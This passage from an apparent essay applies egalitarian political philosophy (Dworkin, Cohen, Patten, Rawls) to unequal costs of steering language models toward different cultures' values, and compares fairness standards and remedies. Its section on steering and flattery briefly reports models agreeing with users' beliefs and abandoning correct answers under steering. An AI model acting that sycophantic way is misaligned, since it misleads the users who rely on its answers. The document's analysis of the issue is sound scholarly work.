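Zhao and colleagues warn that the unequal gains they found don't prove unfairness, because the groups may have started at different distances from the model or differed in how much their members agreed with one another. They regard the gains as a diagnostic rather than a "fairness verdict".

If a group gains little from steering because its members disagree with each other, the group may not be at a disadvantage. A single answer can't suit any group that is evenly divided.

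Distance from the model's default is a weaker defence. The default depends on the text the developers collected and the people whose ratings they used, so if distance explains the extra steering effort, the complaint applies to the default instead. In the running example, the default is 70 and populations A and B average 80 and 20. B's users need four lines of prompt to get within 10 points of their average, while A's users need none. With a default of 30, A would be 50 points away instead, so B's values aren't inherently harder to reach.

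Still, any default will be far from some group's values. The complaint of unfairness is stronger when a model also responds less to steering toward one group than toward another at the same distance, because the need for a default can't explain that difference.

Arora and colleagues describe a "compounding disadvantage" for the cultures that models choose least by default. Even on the milder reading that their data support, a user in Northern Nigeria gets a less suitable answer than a British user, both before and after each adds the same line. The Nigerian user is still at a disadvantage, even though the line helps them more.

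### Expensive tastes

According to the fourth premise, people did not choose the extra effort they need to steer a model. Philosophers have debated a similar problem about "expensive tastes", preferences that cost a lot to satisfy. Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis, who needs old claret and plovers' eggs to be as satisfied as other people are with ordinary food. Dworkin argued that a just society gives people equal resources and lets them bear the cost of their own preferences, so Louis should get nothing extra. The main exception is for cravings that people wish they did not have.

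Applied directly to steering, this view suggests that everyone should get the same model and the same length of prompt. A person whose values take more lines to convey would have no valid complaint. The exception for unwanted values would rarely help, because few religious people wish to be rid of their faith.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees about Louis but gives a different reason, that Louis deliberately cultivated his taste. Cohen contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Fred's hobby, fishing, is cheap, but Paul hates fishing and could not have helped it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. Paul's bad luck is that photography happens to be expensive, and he need not regret loving it.

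This describes culture better than the case of Louis does. People can be glad of the values they grew up with and still object that a model needs a long prompt to reflect them.

Cohen's view is less helpful for people who change their values. An adult who chose to convert to a religion may have a weaker claim than a neighbour who was born into it. To apply this distinction, a provider would have to find out how each user came to their beliefs, which would be intrusive and often impossible.

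Patten (2015), in *Equal Recognition*, avoids this problem by asking whether the surrounding conditions are fair. Patten argues that people should bear the burdens of their preferences only if they live under fair conditions, which include neutral treatment of different ways of life. His example is a group that converts to a religion with worship on Tuesdays, in a society where schools and offices close at weekends. Although the converts chose their religion freely, Patten thinks they have a claim to accommodation in proportion to their numbers.

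The philosopher Jonathan Quong shares the intuition that the converts have a claim, but objects that Dworkin's theory, on which Patten draws, can't support it. On that theory, people who formed their beliefs under fair rules have to accept the resulting disadvantage. Patten replies that conditions have to be fair when people make their claim. Muslims who formed their beliefs under fair conditions in a neutral state could still reasonably complain if the state later made Christianity its official religion.

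Most adults who use language models today are in a similar position, because they formed many of their values before these systems existed. Even on Dworkin's view, they may have a complaint. In a fair market, the price of claret reflects how much other people want it. The effort needed to steer a model toward B's values reflects which texts were plentiful and whose ratings the developer used, not what B's members take from other people, so there is less reason to make them bear that burden.

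### Why a default can't be neutral in every sense

Any default is closer to some people's values than to others', so complaining about a particular one may seem pointless. Whether it is pointless depends on what neutrality requires.

Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Institutions are neutral in aim if they are not designed to favour a particular view of how to live, and neutral in effect if they give no such view an advantage in practice. Rawls accepts a form of neutrality of aim but considers neutrality of effect impracticable, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others.

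A developer that never intended its model to favor one culture's preferences over another's is neutral in aim, so accidental differences in steering effort raise no objection by that standard. No developer could achieve complete neutrality of effect, so if that is the standard, such differences count against every possible model.

The political philosopher Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), argues that both standards give the wrong answer in some cases. A government might make the majority's religion official only to strengthen its own authority, without judging that religion to be better. This would satisfy neutrality of aim but be obvious favouritism. Neutrality of effect would count against even basic freedoms, since boring or unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them.

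Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to be equally accommodating of different ways of life. It concerns what an institution provides rather than how well each group does as a result. Three of Patten's examples show the difference:

- A philanthropist can give two projects equal money or give them whatever amounts would make them equally successful. The first equalises what the philanthropist puts in and the second equalises the results.
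- A town opens a field to any team sport. Softball players benefit, but there are too few cricketers for a game. The town has treated both sports equally, although the results are unequal.
- A government taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%. This is unequal treatment even if it was not meant to favour anyone and nobody changes their behaviour.

Parts of model development resemble these cases. A developer that trains on all the text it can get is like the town that opens its field to everyone, and languages with more text benefit more. Collecting human feedback mainly from North Americans is closer to building facilities for only one sport, because the developer decides whom to recruit. Tokenizers are harder to classify. A provider may charge everyone the same price per token, but if its tokenizer splits an instruction into many more tokens in Amharic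 than in English, Amharic users pay more for the same instruction, as they would under the higher tax.

Neutrality of treatment therefore supports a complaint about a difference in steering cost only when the difference comes from unequal support by the developer. This also answers the objection about defaults. A state has to choose some days for the weekend, but it can still make reasonable arrangements for people who worship on Tuesday. In the same way, a developer that has to accept some default can try to make other positions about as easy to reach.

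Bućan and colleagues think a limit on what a model can reach is a more serious problem than a skewed default. Whoever controls the instructions can change the default, but removing the limit requires further training or changes to the model's internal activity.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by making its model neutral, but only on questions that have a neutral option. In the tests by Bućan and colleagues, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral option 81.6% of the time when it had no persona, compared with 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A recipe, however, has to use particular ingredients, and someone who must decide whether to marry may need more than a balanced list of considerations.

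### What a company owes its users

Patten's theory is about states and does not apply in the same way to private individuals, who can favour their own way of life. A cookery writer, for example, can cover only British food without wronging anyone. The fifth premise is therefore weak for a small provider with many competitors, particularly one that says who its product is for.

The premise is much stronger when people can't avoid a model, for instance because their child's school uses it as a tutor or a government office uses it to answer questions about benefits. Public institutions owe people fair treatment even when they buy the technology from someone else.

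Large providers of general-purpose assistants fall in between. They can't tax or imprison anyone, but they offer one product to people all over the world and have few competitors with very different defaults. This gives them some duty to reduce unequal burdens, though a weaker one than a state would have.

Expense can justify part of the inequality. Suppose it costs $200,000 to collect good data for a language community of any size. That is 2 cents per person for a community of 10 million, but $2 per person for one of 100,000. A developer with a limited budget therefore has a reason to start with the larger community. Patten's view that accommodation should be proportionate to numbers partly supports this.

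Dierking and colleagues restored most of Llama's lost steerability with a small amount of extra training, while largely preserving its new default. If this worked in commercial assistants, expense would be a poor reason for developers not to do it. Spectrum tuning involves more of a trade-off, because the resulting models were more flexible but generally less capable than instruction-tuned ones.

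### People who disagree with their own culture

Steering a model toward a culture can harm the members who disagree with the majority. Suppose four fifths of population B score 5 on the scale from family duty to personal choice, and one fifth score 80. B's average score is 20, but nobody in B scores 20.

| Model's position | Distance from B's majority | Distance from B's minority |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (default) | 65 | 10 |
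| 20 (B's average) | 15 | 60 |

Perfect steering toward the average moves the model 50 points closer to each member of the majority and 50 points further from each member of the minority. If an assistant applied this steering to everyone in B automatically, some of the effort saved for the majority would shift to the minority, who would have to steer the model back.

Training can teach a model to reject minority views. In the preference pairs that Zhao and colleagues used, the rejected reply could support an answer that a large minority of the group had chosen. They acknowledge that a model trained this way represents the group's most common view and "not its range".

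This objection is strong against automatic steering by location but much weaker against steering on request, where each person chooses the perspective they want. An assistant could also describe the range of opinion within a culture, so a user from B would hear the case for both duty and choice. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible research that tested such answers against the views of a particular country or subgroup, so it is unclear how well models would give them.

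### Steering and flattery

A low steering cost is not much of a benefit if the model is easy to steer because it agrees with whatever users seem to believe. Bućan and colleagues note that a wide range of political answers can be a sign of compliance rather than an ability to represent different views. A group with a high steering cost might even seem better off, since the model is less likely to flatter its members.

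But a model can reflect someone's values without agreeing with their factual mistakes. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, DPO produced larger average gains than supervised fine-tuning but smaller shifts on measures of clearly harmful sycophancy. Better representation therefore doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

Being hard to steer is not reliable protection either. The Republican-trained models gained less than the Democrat-trained ones but gave up correct answers somewhat more often.

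### Five standards of fairness

Even people who accept the argument can disagree about what a fair result would be. There are at least five possible standards:

- **Equal effort:** every group gets the same amount of steering.
- **Equal remaining distance:** the model ends up equally close to every group.
- **Equal share of the gap closed:** steering removes the same percentage of each group's starting distance.
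- **Equal off-target harm:** steering does no more damage to other behaviour for one group than for another.
- **A minimum for everyone:** every group can get an adequate result with a reasonable amount of effort.

The first three conflict in the running example. The table uses the prompt lengths that come closest to satisfying each one.

| Standard | Lines for A and B | Remaining distance for A and B | Share of gap closed for A and B |
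|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 1 and 1 | 2 and 20 | 80% and 60% |
| Equal remaining distance | 0 and 4 | 10 and 9 | 0% and 82% |
| Equal share of the gap closed | 1 and 4 | 2 and 9 | 80% and 82% |

The conflict between the second and third standards follows from a simple formula:

remaining distance = (1 − share of the gap closed) × starting distance

B starts five times as far away as A. If steering closes 80% of each gap, B is still five times as far away, at 10 points compared with 2. The two standards agree only if the groups start at the same distance or steering closes both gaps completely. Even then, equal effort would satisfy both standards only if the model responded equally to each group's prompts.

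Equal effort is easy to check and resembles the philanthropist's equal gifts, but it matters whether the effort is the developer's or the users'. A developer could spend the same amount on A and B and still leave B's users with more prompting to do. Patten's theory mainly concerns the developer's support, while steering cost often measures the users' work.

Equal remaining distance is closer to what users care about, but it can require making some of them worse off. In the example, no prompt brings the model closer than 7 points to B. To make the distances equal, the model would have to stay at least 7 points from A, even though one more line would bring it within 2. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it would not help B's users.

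Comparing the share of the gap that steering closes for each group is useful for detecting resistance, because it accounts for how far the model starts from each group's values. Equal shares are less suitable as a goal, because a group that starts far away can still receive much worse answers.

To apply a standard of equal off-target harm, researchers have to decide which changes are harmful. Zhao and colleagues do not treat every change in a model's tone as harmful, because that would assume the original tone was right. Offering less validation may make a model better or worse, but abandoning more correct answers clearly makes it worse. The standard is also insufficient on its own, because a model that ignored all steering would cause no off-target harm but would not help anyone.

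A minimum avoids levelling down and focuses on the people served worst. If the requirement is to get within 10 points using at most four lines, the model in the example is adequate for both groups. If the requirement is within 5 points, no prompt is enough for B, so the developer would have to change the model.

The main difficulty is where to set the minimum. At a tolerance of 20 points, one line would be enough for both groups, although the model would be ten times as far from B as from A. Basing the tolerance on human results, as in the audit protocol, would make it less arbitrary. The minimum should also limit off-target harm and how much disagreement within a group the model erases.

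This minimum standard seems the best one to apply first, since it doesn't require making anyone's service worse to achieve equality and doesn't allow very poor results just because everyone received the same effort. It still permits large differences above the minimum, where equal support from developers, adjusted for each community's size and needs, is a reasonable additional requirement.

### Who would pay for each remedy

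The four main remedies serve different standards and place the cost on different people.

| Remedy | Standard it mainly serves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Move the default | Equal remaining distance | Users close to the old default |
| Subsidise data | A minimum for everyone | Developers, public funders or other customers |
| Build local models | A minimum for everyone | Local governments, companies and universities |
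| Let users choose | Equal effort, if steering works equally well for everyone | Mostly users |

**Moving the default** to 50 would put the model 30 points from both A and B. If steering then closed the same share of the gap for each, the remaining distances would be equal. But if A has nine times as many people as B, the average distance from a user's population would rise from 14 points to 30, and A's users would have to do more steering. These losses make an exact midpoint hard to defend, although a smaller move could still be worthwhile when a default doesn't reflect the values of a large part of the world.

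Developers could instead set a different default in each country. This would help national majorities without changing the default elsewhere, but it would shift the extra effort of steering the model to dissenters, immigrants and anyone who wanted an outside view.

**Subsidising data** can bring a model closer to a poorly served group's values without making it worse for others. One objection is that people should not have to pay for benefits that only others receive. Rawls argued that when the distribution of wealth is already just, people should pay for optional public goods in proportion to how much they benefit. Patten uses this idea to explain why it would be unfair to spend everyone's taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and nothing on other interests.

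That reasoning supports the objection less here. B's users may already pay the same subscription as A's for a product that suits them less well. If so, part of their money supports development that mainly benefits A, and spending some of it on data about B would make the exchange fairer.

No developer can pay for detailed data on every community, but giving special support to none of them isn't necessarily fairer than supporting some. Patten makes a similar argument about minority rights. If the majority's culture is already built into public institutions, refusing to help any minority is no fairer than helping some. Developers could reasonably choose which communities to support using general criteria, such as a community's size and how badly the model serves it.

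**Local models** give people in a country more control over the data and the model's defaults, but they shift the expense to local institutions, some of which have much less money than the companies whose models serve their people poorly. The regional models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested also gained little from steering, possibly because of their size. Minorities may be no better off with a local model if the national majority or the government decides which values count.

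**Letting users choose** is the best protection for people who disagree with their own culture. It resembles what Patten calls "privatization", in which the state sets general rules and leaves people to pursue their own ways of life. But choice is fair only if the options work. Offering both A and B does little for B's users if choosing B produces a caricature, and offering a choice can't remove a limit in the model itself.

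Users may also have less choice than it seems. Bućan and colleagues point out that system prompts are mainly available to developers and platforms, and that software can build a profile from someone's past conversations. Nobody deliberately writes such a profile, and the person it describes may be unable to inspect it. A plain-language profile that users can read, edit and turn off would partly solve this.

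Somebody else may make the choice for children. Parents, schools, companies and regulators could all claim the right to set an AI tutor's default values, and the child is the least able to challenge their decision.
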